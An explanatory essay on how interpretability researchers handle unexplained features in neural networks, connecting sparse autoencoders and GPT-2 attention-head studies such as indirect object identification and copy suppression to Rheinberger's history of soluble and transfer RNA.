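# How interpretability researchers treat unexplained features in neural networks

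## What are features and circuits, and when is one unexplained?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on data. Engineers design the procedure but do not write the rules that the finished network follows, and most of those rules are unknown. Interpretability researchers try to establish which parts of the network do what. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers now mainly study the transformer, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

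Interpretability researchers often find something in a neural network before they can explain it. They may delete one small part of a language model and see the model's answers get worse, without knowing what that part did. Researchers have not settled on terms for these findings, and the most common term, "feature", has several conflicting meanings.

### The parts of a transformer

When a network processes an input, each layer turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the input, while the network's parameters stay fixed after training. Each position in a list is called a unit, or neuron.

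A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, so a network can represent information along a direction in that space (a particular mixture of units) as well as in a single unit. In a space that represents words, for example, subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a rough gender direction. To measure how strongly an activation *h* points along a direction *w* of length one, a researcher takes the dot product *w·h* by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that individual units deserve special attention only where the architecture singles them out, typically by applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Elsewhere the axes are arbitrary, and one could rotate them without changing what the network computes.

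A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Every component adds its output to that vector. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer *ℓ* is

h_ℓ = h₀ + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output)

where h₀ encodes the token itself. Because the contributions add, a researcher can study them one at a time. The MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token a head computes a query, and for each earlier token a key and a value. The match between query and keys yields a set of weights that sum to one, and the head adds the correspondingly weighted mixture of values, after a further linear map, to the current token's stream.

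A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues formally define it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flows of information between them. Some researchers look for the smallest set of heads and MLP blocks that reproduces a whole capability, such as comparing two numbers, across a dataset of examples. Others trace how internal features combine to produce the output for a single prompt. Both groups call the result a circuit, but a circuit traced for one prompt may not hold for any other.

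Most of the causal evidence comes from two interventions, ablation and activation patching. In ablation, the researcher removes or neutralises a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and sees what changes. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. Suppose the prompts ask for the capitals of France and Italy. If copying one attention head's output from the Italian run into the French run moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that output carries information that affects the answer.

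Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a successful patch shows only that changing this component is sufficient to shift the behaviour, on average, over the prompts tested. Changing other components might also be sufficient. Ablation can lead researchers to underestimate a component's role. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, observe that removing a part the network uses may change nothing if the network has redundant pathways.

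### Why units are hard to read

Elhage and colleagues found that a unit in a large language model seems rarely to stand for just one thing. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated properties of the input. One proposed reason is that a network may represent more features (here, properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

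Three features in a plane show how this can work. Draw three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If the features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the activation is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃

To read the first feature, take the dot product with w₁. Any two of the arrows have a dot product of cos 120° = −0.5, so the reading comes out as

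w₁·h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

Each reading also includes −0.5 times the strength of every other active feature, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. When only the second feature is present, at strength one, the three readings are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns them into 0, 1 and 0, which match the feature strengths in the input. When the first two features are both present at strength one, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and *h* is zero, so no method of reading can distinguish this input from one that contains none of them.

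The arrangement therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once. It can then help a great deal, because the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks. It is less certain that superposition explains what happens in large language models, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. They point to a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for every feature to have its own.

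### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features do overlap in this way, looking at units one by one will not separate them. The tool that researchers have used most for the job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions out of many. It has two parts:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and cuts off the negative values. The result *z* is longer than *h*, two to sixteen times as long in the typical settings that Barez and colleagues list. Each entry of *z* is a latent. The decoder holds one direction for each latent and adds these directions up in the amounts that *z* specifies, plus a constant. Its output ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise, averaged over a large sample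 of activations,

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared error falls as the reconstruction gets closer to the original. The other term penalizes the total activity of the latents, and λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity.

The three arrows in the plane sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged. An activation equal to w₂ can therefore be coded as (0, 1, 0), (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) or (1, 2, 1) with the same squared error. The total activity of these codes is 1, 2.5 and 4, so the penalty favors the first, which has a single active latent.

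The sparsity penalty also makes latent values too small, which researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 0.2, the loss on that same activation is lowest when the latent has a value of 0.9, although the true strength is 1. Several variants of the design are meant to avoid this. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) control sparsity directly by keeping only the *k* largest latents for each input and setting the rest to zero.

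A low loss doesn't prove that the latents match what the network represents. When all three features in the plane are present and cancel out, an autoencoder that outputs only zeros gives a perfect reconstruction but misses all three. Joshi and colleagues point out more generally that many different sparse decompositions can score about equally well. The loss also doesn't measure meaning. Training produces only numbered directions, so someone has to look at the texts on which a latent is most active and propose a description. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat that description as a hypothesis to be tested on texts that weren't used to come up with it.

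### What researchers mean by "feature"

Many papers call the latents themselves features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), for example, uses this technical meaning and leaves how such features relate to human concepts as a question to investigate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) explains that others prefer "latent" because "feature" already has too many meanings.

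Joshi and colleagues list four meanings of "feature". A feature may be an individual neuron, or a linear direction in activation space whose dot product with the activations varies with some property of interest. In what they call the dominant current usage, it is a dictionary element, one of the directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned. In work on circuits, it may be a node, a component that experiments have implicated in a behaviour. All four are things inside the model that a researcher can intervene on. Joshi and colleagues themselves use an even more minimal definition, in which a feature is any subspace of the representation, and further evidence is needed to determine whether it means anything.

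Elhage and colleagues came at the word from the other side, that of the input. They weighed three candidate definitions and found fault with each:

- A feature could be any function of the input. That lets in too much: "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two.
- A feature could be a property that humans understand. That leaves out too much. If AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, relies on a chemical pattern that no chemist has yet recognised, the pattern should still count.
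- A feature could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote with this one in mind, while conceding that it is slightly circular.

They thought it unwise to commit to any definition early, a view that others dispute.

The two lists hardly overlap, and a distinction from the philosophy of mind explains why. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Joshi and colleagues' four meanings are all kinds of vehicle. Elhage and colleagues were trying to say which contents qualify as features, though their preferred definition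 identifies contents by the vehicles that a larger network would have. Williams and colleagues add that the two senses raise separate research questions. For example, researchers can ask what a language model represents about its user, and also whether it does so with single neurons or with directions spread across many.

In the vehicle sense of "feature", an unexplained feature is a direction that represents something nobody has identified. The phrase is close to a contradiction if a feature is by definition a property that humans understand. Barez and colleagues' survey introduces features as representations of human-interpretable concepts, yet it allows that a concept may have no natural human description. Its formal definition requires only that the feature's activation predict the concept and causally affect its expression, so a feature can qualify even if nobody can name it.

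### Three kinds of unexplained object

Sharkey and colleagues define reverse engineering a network as decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing those descriptions. A description has to cover both what makes a part activate and what its activation does later in the network. Researchers can get stuck at any of these points, and what remains unexplained depends on where they do.

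Sometimes a component has a measured effect but no known function. For example, a researcher might ablate an attention head and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. This measurement does not show what information the head moves, or under what conditions. Naming a component after its effect can claim more than the experiment showed. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, a model's declining of a harmful request. If replacing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, the experiment supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not support calling that layer the refusal mechanism, or expecting the effect to persist against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

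A latent or unit may also be active on the same group of inputs time after time, so that there is something to describe, but no reader can state what the inputs have in common. The reader may have missed the shared property, or it may be one for which people have no word, a possibility that Barez and colleagues take seriously and consider underexplored. A latent can also have a plausible label and remain unexplained by the standard of Lamsiyah and colleagues, who rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the latent. Support is moderate when the description predicts activity on unseen texts, both those that should activate the latent and those that should not. It is stronger when the description also holds up against near misses and counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

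The last kind is a remainder. Whatever a sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce is its reconstruction error,

e = h − ĥ

Researchers find the reconstruction error by subtracting an autoencoder's reconstruction from the original activations, not by noticing something interesting. A different autoencoder trained on the same activations would leave a different error. The error can greatly affect performance. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao's team replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Some researchers include the error in their circuits as a separate node so that the parts still sum to the original activations, but that node contains what Sharkey and colleagues call "everything else".

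One object can be unexplained in more than one of these ways. A latent that no one can describe may still change the model's output when a researcher turns it up, and the GPT-4 result is a measured effect of reconstruction error. Progress would mean something different in each case. For the attention head, it would be an account of what the head computes that is good enough to predict its effect on new inputs. For the latent, it would be a description that stays accurate on unseen text. For the reconstruction error, researchers would first need a way to divide it into parts that they could then try to describe.

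## What are epistemic things and experimental systems?

Biologists have often worked with something in the laboratory for years before they could say what it was. Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, a historian of science who previously worked in molecular biology for about fifteen years, built an account of research around such objects, most fully in his 1997 book *Toward a History of Epistemic Things*. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position when they can measure an attention head's effect but can't explain it.

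### Rheinberger's terms

An epistemic thing is the object researchers study in a line of experiments while they do not quite know what it is. Rheinberger (2004), in *Experimental Systems*, describes it as embodying what one does not yet exactly know in a form one can manipulate. For example, a biochemist can heat, dilute or divide a liver extract that makes a little protein for unknown reasons. The question "How do cells make proteins?" is not an epistemic thing by itself, because she cannot manipulate it in these ways.

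Technical objects are the instruments, materials and procedures that researchers use to study an epistemic thing. Researchers know these well enough to rely on them, and the choice of instruments limits what they can find out. Rheinberger adds in his 2011 essay *Consistency from the perspective of an experimental systems approach to the sciences* that testing and calibration probably take up most of an experimenter's working time. If the extract and the centrifuge both behaved unpredictably, no one could tell which had caused an odd result.

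He links this to what the sociologist Robert Merton called "specified ignorance", meaning ignorance definite enough to work on. A biochemist who knows only that protein synthesis is mysterious can't plan her next experiment, but she can if she knows that one portion of a cell extract is necessary for making protein, even without knowing what it contributes.

An experimental system is the smallest working unit of research. It includes the instruments, materials, skills and workspace that a group needs, together with the epistemic thing. Rheinberger took the word "system" from biologists' laboratory talk and deliberately keeps its meaning loose. He also wants the unit to last, and *On the Narrative Order of Experimentation* gives a system's typical lifespan as ten to twenty years. On this point he sides with the immunologist Ludwik Fleck, who in the 1930s described research as a stream of connected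 experiments, against Karl Popper, who treated experiments as separate acts.

An experimental system stays productive only if researchers vary it as they repeat it. They repeat a procedure so that their results remain comparable, and each time they change something, perhaps one ingredient, which may produce a result that nobody foresaw. Repeating the procedure unchanged only demonstrates a known effect. Mahlon Hoagland, who co-discovered transfer RNA, called experimental systems "generators of surprise".

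"Epistemic" and "technical" are roles, and an object can move from one to the other. Rheinberger gave an example in a 2025 interview, The HPS Podcast's *Hans-Jörg Rheinberger on 'Epistemic Things'*. In the 1920s, researchers at the Technical University in Berlin wanted to know what they could do with a high-voltage electron beam deflected by magnets. Within about twenty years, the beam was part of the electron microscope, an instrument that other laboratories used to study other things. An object can also move the other way, when a routine ingredient or piece of apparatus turns out to need investigation itself.

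### From liver slices to soluble RNA

Rheinberger developed these terms by studying the history of protein synthesis. Proteins are chains of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. In 1945 Paul Zamecnik, at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, began to study how cells join amino acids into proteins. Rheinberger explains in *A Brief History of Protein Biosynthesis and Ribosome Research* that cancer research programs supported much of this work, so most groups used animal tissue, especially rat liver, instead of bacteria. Radioactive atoms also became widely available after the war, which let researchers give tissue a radioactive amino acid, extract the protein later and measure its radioactivity.

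Zamecnik's group first did this with slices of rat liver. In one experiment they added dinitrophenol, a chemical that interferes with how cells store energy in phosphate bonds, and the protein stopped taking up radioactive amino acids. The result suggested that cells need this energy to make protein. The group could learn little more from slices, so they had to break the cells open to study the parts of the process separately.

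They took three years, from 1948 to 1951, to show that broken cells could make protein in a test tube. Part of the difficulty was knowing whether they had succeeded. Other laboratories had already reported the "incorporation" of amino acids into protein, but some of these results came from turnover reactions that did not join amino acids into new chains.

In 1951 Philip Siekevitz, a member of the group, used a centrifuge to separate the liver extract into fractions. No fraction was active alone, but the activity returned when he recombined them all. By 1953 the group had a faster centrifuge and needed only two fractions, a sediment of small particles called microsomes and the liquid above it. They also had to add ATP, a molecule that supplies energy for many reactions in cells.

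At this stage the liquid was just an ingredient that made the test work. Then Hoagland, who joined the laboratory in late 1953, applied a technique from Fritz Lipmann's neighbouring laboratory. His results suggested that ATP activates amino acids, preparing them chemically for joining. The group came to see the liquid as a set of enzymes that carry out this step. In Rheinberger's terms, part of the technical equipment had become an epistemic thing.

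Late in 1955 Zamecnik asked whether the same mixture also made RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Cells use ATP to build RNA as well as for energy, so he added radioactive ATP and looked for new radioactive RNA. In a parallel experiment he used ordinary ATP and a radioactive amino acid, leucine. His notebook records that the leucine seemed to have attached to RNA too. This RNA was in the liquid, or soluble fraction, so researchers called it "soluble RNA". According to DNA from the Beginning, an educational website on genetics, Zamecnik had put the project on hold when Hoagland took it up, and the results appeared in 1957.

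### From soluble RNA to transfer RNA

The name "soluble RNA" referred to how the group had obtained the molecule and did not specify its function. By the end of 1957, at least three more groups, in Utrecht, Pasadena and New York, were studying compounds of amino acids with RNA. Between them, the groups listed what these molecules and their enzymes did and did not do. The RNA appeared to be a biochemical intermediate that amino acids attach to before they become part of a protein.

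Francis Crick had meanwhile predicted a similar molecule from theory. *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life* recounts that he proposed, in a 1955 letter to the "RNA Tie Club", that an adaptor molecule matches amino acids to a nucleic acid template. Each adaptor would carry one amino acid and pair with a matching stretch of the template, much as the two strands of DNA pair with each other. Rheinberger remarks that Crick evidently didn't think the idea important enough to publish at the time, and that it became prominent only when biologists connected it with soluble RNA. They later renamed soluble RNA "transfer RNA" at the suggestion of the biochemist Richard Schweet.

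Nobody in Zamecnik's laboratory was looking for transfer RNA. Zamecnik was testing for RNA synthesis, and the radioactive leucine appeared in a parallel run. Crick had predicted such a molecule, but his prediction did not lead to the experiment.

As the experiments changed, researchers changed their view of what the soluble fraction contained. They treated it first as an ingredient, then as a set of enzymes, then as an RNA that picks up amino acids, and finally as the adaptor between nucleic acids and proteins. Their work changed with each view. They could try to purify an activating enzyme when they thought the fraction contained several, and once they thought it contained the adaptor, they could hope to find the genetic code in it, the rule by which a sequence of RNA bases specifies a sequence of amino acids.

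Hoagland did hope for this, and thought of transfer RNA as a possible "Rosetta Stone". But Zamecnik and Liza Hecht found that the amino acid always attaches to the same three bases, CCA, at one end of the molecule, so the bases there do not differ from one amino acid to another. Robert Holley spent about eight years determining the full base sequence of a single transfer RNA. By the time he presented it, other researchers had already solved the code in a different way.

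Retellings can easily leave out these turns. Rheinberger compares two of Zamecnik's accounts. At the end of the 1950s, Zamecnik still spoke of "microsomes", "soluble RNA" and amino acids that were "incorporated", words that stayed close to his procedures. In 1979, he described the laboratory as if it had been doing molecular biology from the start, saying that it had studied ribosomes (the later name for purified microsomes) since the late 1940s and had discovered transfer RNA in the mid-1950s. Someone who read only the later account would think the group had known what it was looking for.

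Rheinberger sees a similar pattern in the work of the botanist Carl Correns. In the 1890s Correns crossed varieties of maize and peas to study xenia, the appearance of the pollinating variety's traits in the seed and fruit of the mother plant. Four years into the work, he noticed a ratio of about 3:1 between the original traits in the second generation of pea hybrids. He continued the same crossings and records, but the object of his experiments changed from xenia to Mendel's laws of heredity, and he reread all of them as evidence for those laws.

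### Reading the genetic code

In 1958 Marvin Lamborg joined Zamecnik and got protein synthesis going in extracts of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Other laboratories soon adopted the system, including Marshall Nirenberg's at the National Institutes of Health near Washington. Nirenberg (2004), in *Deciphering the genetic code*, recalls that his immediate aim was to find out whether messenger RNA existed. Messenger RNA was then a hypothetical RNA that would carry a gene's instructions to the place where the cell makes protein. If it existed, adding the right RNA to an extract should make the extract produce more protein. In the longer term he wanted to make the enzyme penicillinase in the test tube.

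At first, RNA from one strain of bacteria raised penicillinase production by only 10 to 15 per cent, too little to build on. Heinrich Matthaei then joined Nirenberg, and they began to measure radioactive amino acids in protein generally. Nirenberg credits much of their later progress to three technical changes that he calls trivial. They learned to freeze extracts without losing activity. They incubated each extract for 40 minutes with an enzyme that destroys DNA, until it had almost stopped making its own protein, so that any effect of added RNA stood out. And they washed their samples on filters instead of spinning them repeatedly in a centrifuge. They could now do in one day what had previously taken eight to ten.

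Matthaei and Nirenberg used this system to test an artificial RNA, poly(U), in which every base is uracil. Matthaei prepared twenty solutions, each containing all twenty amino acids with a different one made radioactive. Sharrer, in *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*, dates the experiment to 27 May 1961. Only phenylalanine went into protein in response to poly(U). A code word made only of uracil therefore stood for phenylalanine, and it was the first word of the code to be deciphered.

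This discovery was less accidental than that of soluble RNA. Nirenberg had designed the test to detect a single amino acid, and he reports that at least three laboratories independently had the idea of using artificial RNA. Mirko Beljansky, in Severo Ochoa's laboratory, spent a year trying it with poly(A), in which every base is adenine. Alfred Tissières tried the same in James Watson's laboratory. Neither saw any product. Researchers at the time usually collected protein by precipitating it with trichloroacetic acid, which does not precipitate polylysine, the chain that poly(A) specifies. Their extracts may well have been making polylysine that this method failed to collect.

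Transfer RNA itself later became a tool. Nirenberg's group and Ochoa's had used mixed artificial RNAs to determine which bases each code word contains, but not their order. Nirenberg's group then tested RNA pieces made of three bases in a known order to see which transfer RNA, carrying its amino acid, each piece caused to bind to ribosomes. By 1966 they had deciphered the code. The experiment with artificial RNA also became routine. Rheinberger recalls that when he entered the laboratory about twenty years later, he used it to check whether a batch of ribosomes was any good, and no one had research questions about the test itself.

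### Does the account explain anything?

Rheinberger's terms fit the history of transfer RNA closely, as one would expect, since he developed them from that history. They are also very broad. Almost anything that researchers work with but do not understand counts as an epistemic thing, and researchers cannot use the definition to predict which experimental system will be productive. Ernest Gale and Joan Folkes in Cambridge also had a cell-free system, made from staphylococci, which they used to study how protein synthesis depends on nucleic acids. The same terms describe their work equally well, even though they got stuck.

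Rheinberger would grant part of this, since he thinks new knowledge is by nature impossible to anticipate and so offers no theory that predicts discoveries. But his focus on equipment does help to explain particular outcomes after the fact. A history of ideas could not explain why Beljansky and Tissières failed where Matthaei succeeded, because all three were pursuing the same idea. The difference lay in the choice of artificial RNA and in a step for collecting protein, though this explains only one episode.

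Rheinberger draws a general account from a single case, and it is unclear how widely that account applies. Michel Morange, a biologist and historian who is a friend of Rheinberger's, reviewed the book's influence after 25 years in *Experimental Systems in the Co‐Construction of Scientific Knowledge* (2022). He attributes much of the book's lasting interest to its conclusion that Zamecnik's system is representative of all experimental systems. Rheinberger defends such generalisation by comparing a case study to an experiment, which scientists also treat as an instance of something wider. But scientists trust an experiment more when others have repeated it under different conditions, and a historian who picks one celebrated success has not done that. Morange notes that historians have since studied viruses, fruit flies and the plant *Arabidopsis* in a similar way. These studies broaden the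 support within biology but provide little evidence about fields that have no organisms or extracts.

Morange criticizes Rheinberger for leaving too little room for images and metaphors in scientists' thinking. The history of transfer RNA supports this criticism. Experiments showed that amino acids attach to a soluble RNA, but to see that RNA as an adaptor, biologists also had to think of the cell as translating a coded message, an idea they could not have got from the experiments alone. An account of experimental systems that leaves out where such ideas come from only partly explains how soluble RNA came to be understood as transfer RNA.

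### Truth and error

If scientific objects take shape inside experimental systems, can researchers using a system ever be wrong about its object? Rheinberger denies that scientists construct epistemic things in the way they construct instruments. In the interview he calls them pieces of nature, from which an experiment brings out one aspect at a time. He takes his definition of reality from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, for whom trusting that a thing is real means expecting that it may still show itself in ways nobody has thought of. Transfer RNA easily fits this definition, since it disrupted even Hoagland's plan to read the genetic code from it.

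Surprise is not enough, however, because artefacts can also be surprising, and can recur whenever someone repeats the procedure. The early reports of "incorporation" rested on real radioactivity, but it was a mistake to treat this as proof that amino acids had joined into chains. Biochemists needed further tests to tell whether they had.

Nirenberg took this kind of precaution with poly(U). He thought no one would believe the result unless he and Matthaei identified the radioactive product. They broke it down with acid and recovered the expected amount of phenylalanine. They also showed that it behaved like authentic polyphenylalanine, which dissolves in hardly anything except an unusual mixture of hydrogen bromide and acetic acid. These checks relied on known chemistry rather than on the extract that had produced the result.

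In the 2011 essay, Rheinberger warns that test-tube systems are prone to artefacts and that researchers must keep relating their results to what happens in living cells. His account therefore allows for error and describes how laboratories correct it, but he doesn't say when a check is good enough or give a standard for deciding whether a given result is an artefact.

Morange thinks that many later historians ignored Rheinberger's insistence that scientific knowledge has a particular claim to truth. These historians showed how scientists had built up their results, but they neglected to ask why the results held. He calls the process co-construction, meaning that scientists form the concepts but the thing they are trying to explain constrains them through the experimental system. On that reading, scientists chose the name "transfer RNA" but could not choose whether leucine attached to RNA.

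### Applications to machine learning

Few writers have applied these ideas to machine learning, and those who have mostly focused on things other than the insides of trained models. Offert, Kim and Cai (2024) come closest in *Synthesizing Proteins on the Graphics Card*, whose title echoes Rheinberger's subtitle, *Synthesizing Proteins in the Test Tube*. They ask what kind of knowledge transformers make possible, given that the same architecture can predict both the next word of a text and the folded shape of a protein. They point out that a transformer turns separate symbols into points in a continuous space before it applies attention, and they conclude that even a language model is not strictly a model of language.

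They cite Rheinberger once, in their conclusion, where they suggest that the transformer could be a "self-defining epistemic object". They compare it to the Turing machine, an imaginary device that also defines what is computable. This differs from Rheinberger's usage, in which an epistemic thing is what researchers cannot yet define. They also discuss the architecture as a whole and do not follow a series of experiments on any component of a trained network.

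Other applications of the concept are less closely related to interpretability. Borck (2022), in *Tactile Vision Epistemic Things and Data Visualization*, considers what happens to epistemic things when life scientists work mainly with patterns in large data sets. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) uses the concept to examine how an object of study takes shape when scholars work with AI systems. The AI is a partner in that inquiry, and the object may be any scholarly topic.

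No one appears to have published a detailed application of Rheinberger's concepts to mechanistic interpretability. Calling an attention head or a latent an epistemic thing is therefore a new reading of Rheinberger, and its usefulness has to be shown on particular cases. An attention head that researchers can ablate but cannot explain clearly resembles an epistemic thing, because it is manipulable and still undefined. The prompts, the ablation code and the measure of the model's performance are the technical objects. A sparse autoencoder may play either role, depending on whether researchers trust it as an instrument or are trying to find out what its latents represent.

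One difficulty in applying Rheinberger's account to a trained network is that the network is a mathematical object. Rheinberger meant his account to cover the empirical sciences, and in the 2011 essay he left open whether parts of logic and mathematics have comparable structures. An interpretability researcher with access to a model can read every parameter and calculate any activation, whereas Zamecnik could not have listed every molecule in his extract. Rheinberger also says that people understand technical objects because they have built them, and people build neural networks.

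*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests an answer by describing interpretability as "The Strange Science", in which researchers study formal systems empirically, by observing, forming conjectures and trying to refute them. Since nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows, researchers can have a complete copy of it without knowing how it works. They use experiments to look for a description of how its numbers work together. Rheinberger's more recent remarks are compatible with this. When the interviewer asked him about psychology, he replied that something like an epistemic thing appears wherever there are open-ended research questions, and that it matters little whether that thing is material.

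## How does an unexplained component become an explanation, and then a tool?

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For a few of these 144 heads, researchers started with a puzzling measurement and worked out a description that others could test. Induction heads, which researchers first found in even smaller models, have gone beyond that stage, and checking for them is now routine.

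### The circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong answer is "John", the subject. They called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Logits are the numbers a model assigns to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

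To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with a form of activation patching they call path patching. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits. If the logit difference dropped, the head had been helping to produce the right answer along that route. They then looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on back through the model.

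They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. In the example sentence, the main ones work like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on the information that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred.
2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) pick up this information and alter the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
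3. Name mover heads, also at the last word, attend mostly to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The evidence for these labels varies. The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). To test whether they copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. For the duplicate token heads, they mostly examined attention patterns, and they list further checks they did not have time to do.

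The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference when the researchers knocked out all the other heads. But a circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts that the model uses, so they also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made their logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, most of the full model's original 3.56. The circuit also doesn't explain the MLP blocks. The model can't do the task without those after the first layer, but the researchers left their role for later work.

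Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, a passage that repeats both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead. They concede that someone could have thought of such passages without knowing the circuit.

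### Negative heads and backup heads

Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so in the intact model these heads work against the right answer. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they help the model to hedge, because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. The name described what the heads did on IOI sentences, but nobody yet knew what they did on other text or whether they helped the model to hedge.

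The other surprise came when the researchers checked for missing parts by knocking out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, and heads that had contributed little were now writing "Mary" to the output. The researchers picked the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers, although only four had closely resembled name movers before the knockout. One of the other four had seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

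Calling these heads "backup" implies that they are there to stand in for others. Wang and colleagues proposed but did not test the idea that the model had learned to tolerate failures because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. At this stage, both groups of heads were epistemic things in Rheinberger's sense.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, asked what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Their answer has three steps, which they illustrate with "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war":

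1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", a word that has already appeared.
2. At "and", the head's query carries this prediction and matches the key of the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

They call this copy suppression. It also explains the head's behaviour on IOI sentences. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the head suppresses it. This hurts the prediction here because the copied word happens to be correct, but over ordinary text the head improves the model's predictions.

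To check this account, the researchers sampled passages from the 5 per cent where the head had the greatest effect, and 80 per cent of the sample met numerical conditions for all three steps. They also examined the head's parameters, in case the pattern held only for certain words. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended to that token alone. In 84.7 per cent of cases, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They then calculated which earlier token the head would attend to most when the model was predicting a given token. In 95.7 per cent of cases, it was the predicted token itself.

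The researchers' main test was a restricted ablation, which removes everything the head does except copy suppression. The head mixes vectors, one for each earlier token. The researchers kept only the vectors whose tokens were among the 5 per cent that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and from each of these only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with average values.

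They measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which says how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. For comparison, they also replaced the head's entire direct contribution to the output with its average. The share of the effect that copy suppression explains is

share explained = 1 − D(restricted ablation) / D(full ablation)

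with both divergences averaged over ordinary text. The result was 76.9 per cent. In other words, the restricted ablation disturbed the model's predictions 23.1 per cent as much as the full one did. In the 1 per cent of cases where the full ablation mattered most, the share explained rose to 88.1 per cent.

The 76.9 per cent figure doesn't measure how well the description alone predicts what the head does, because the restricted ablation still uses the head's own attention weights for the tokens it keeps. A stricter test, in which the head's queries contained only the directions of predicted tokens, recovered less of the effect. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a copied word. They also don't know why such heads form. The heads may correct earlier components that copy too readily, or keep the model from becoming overconfident.

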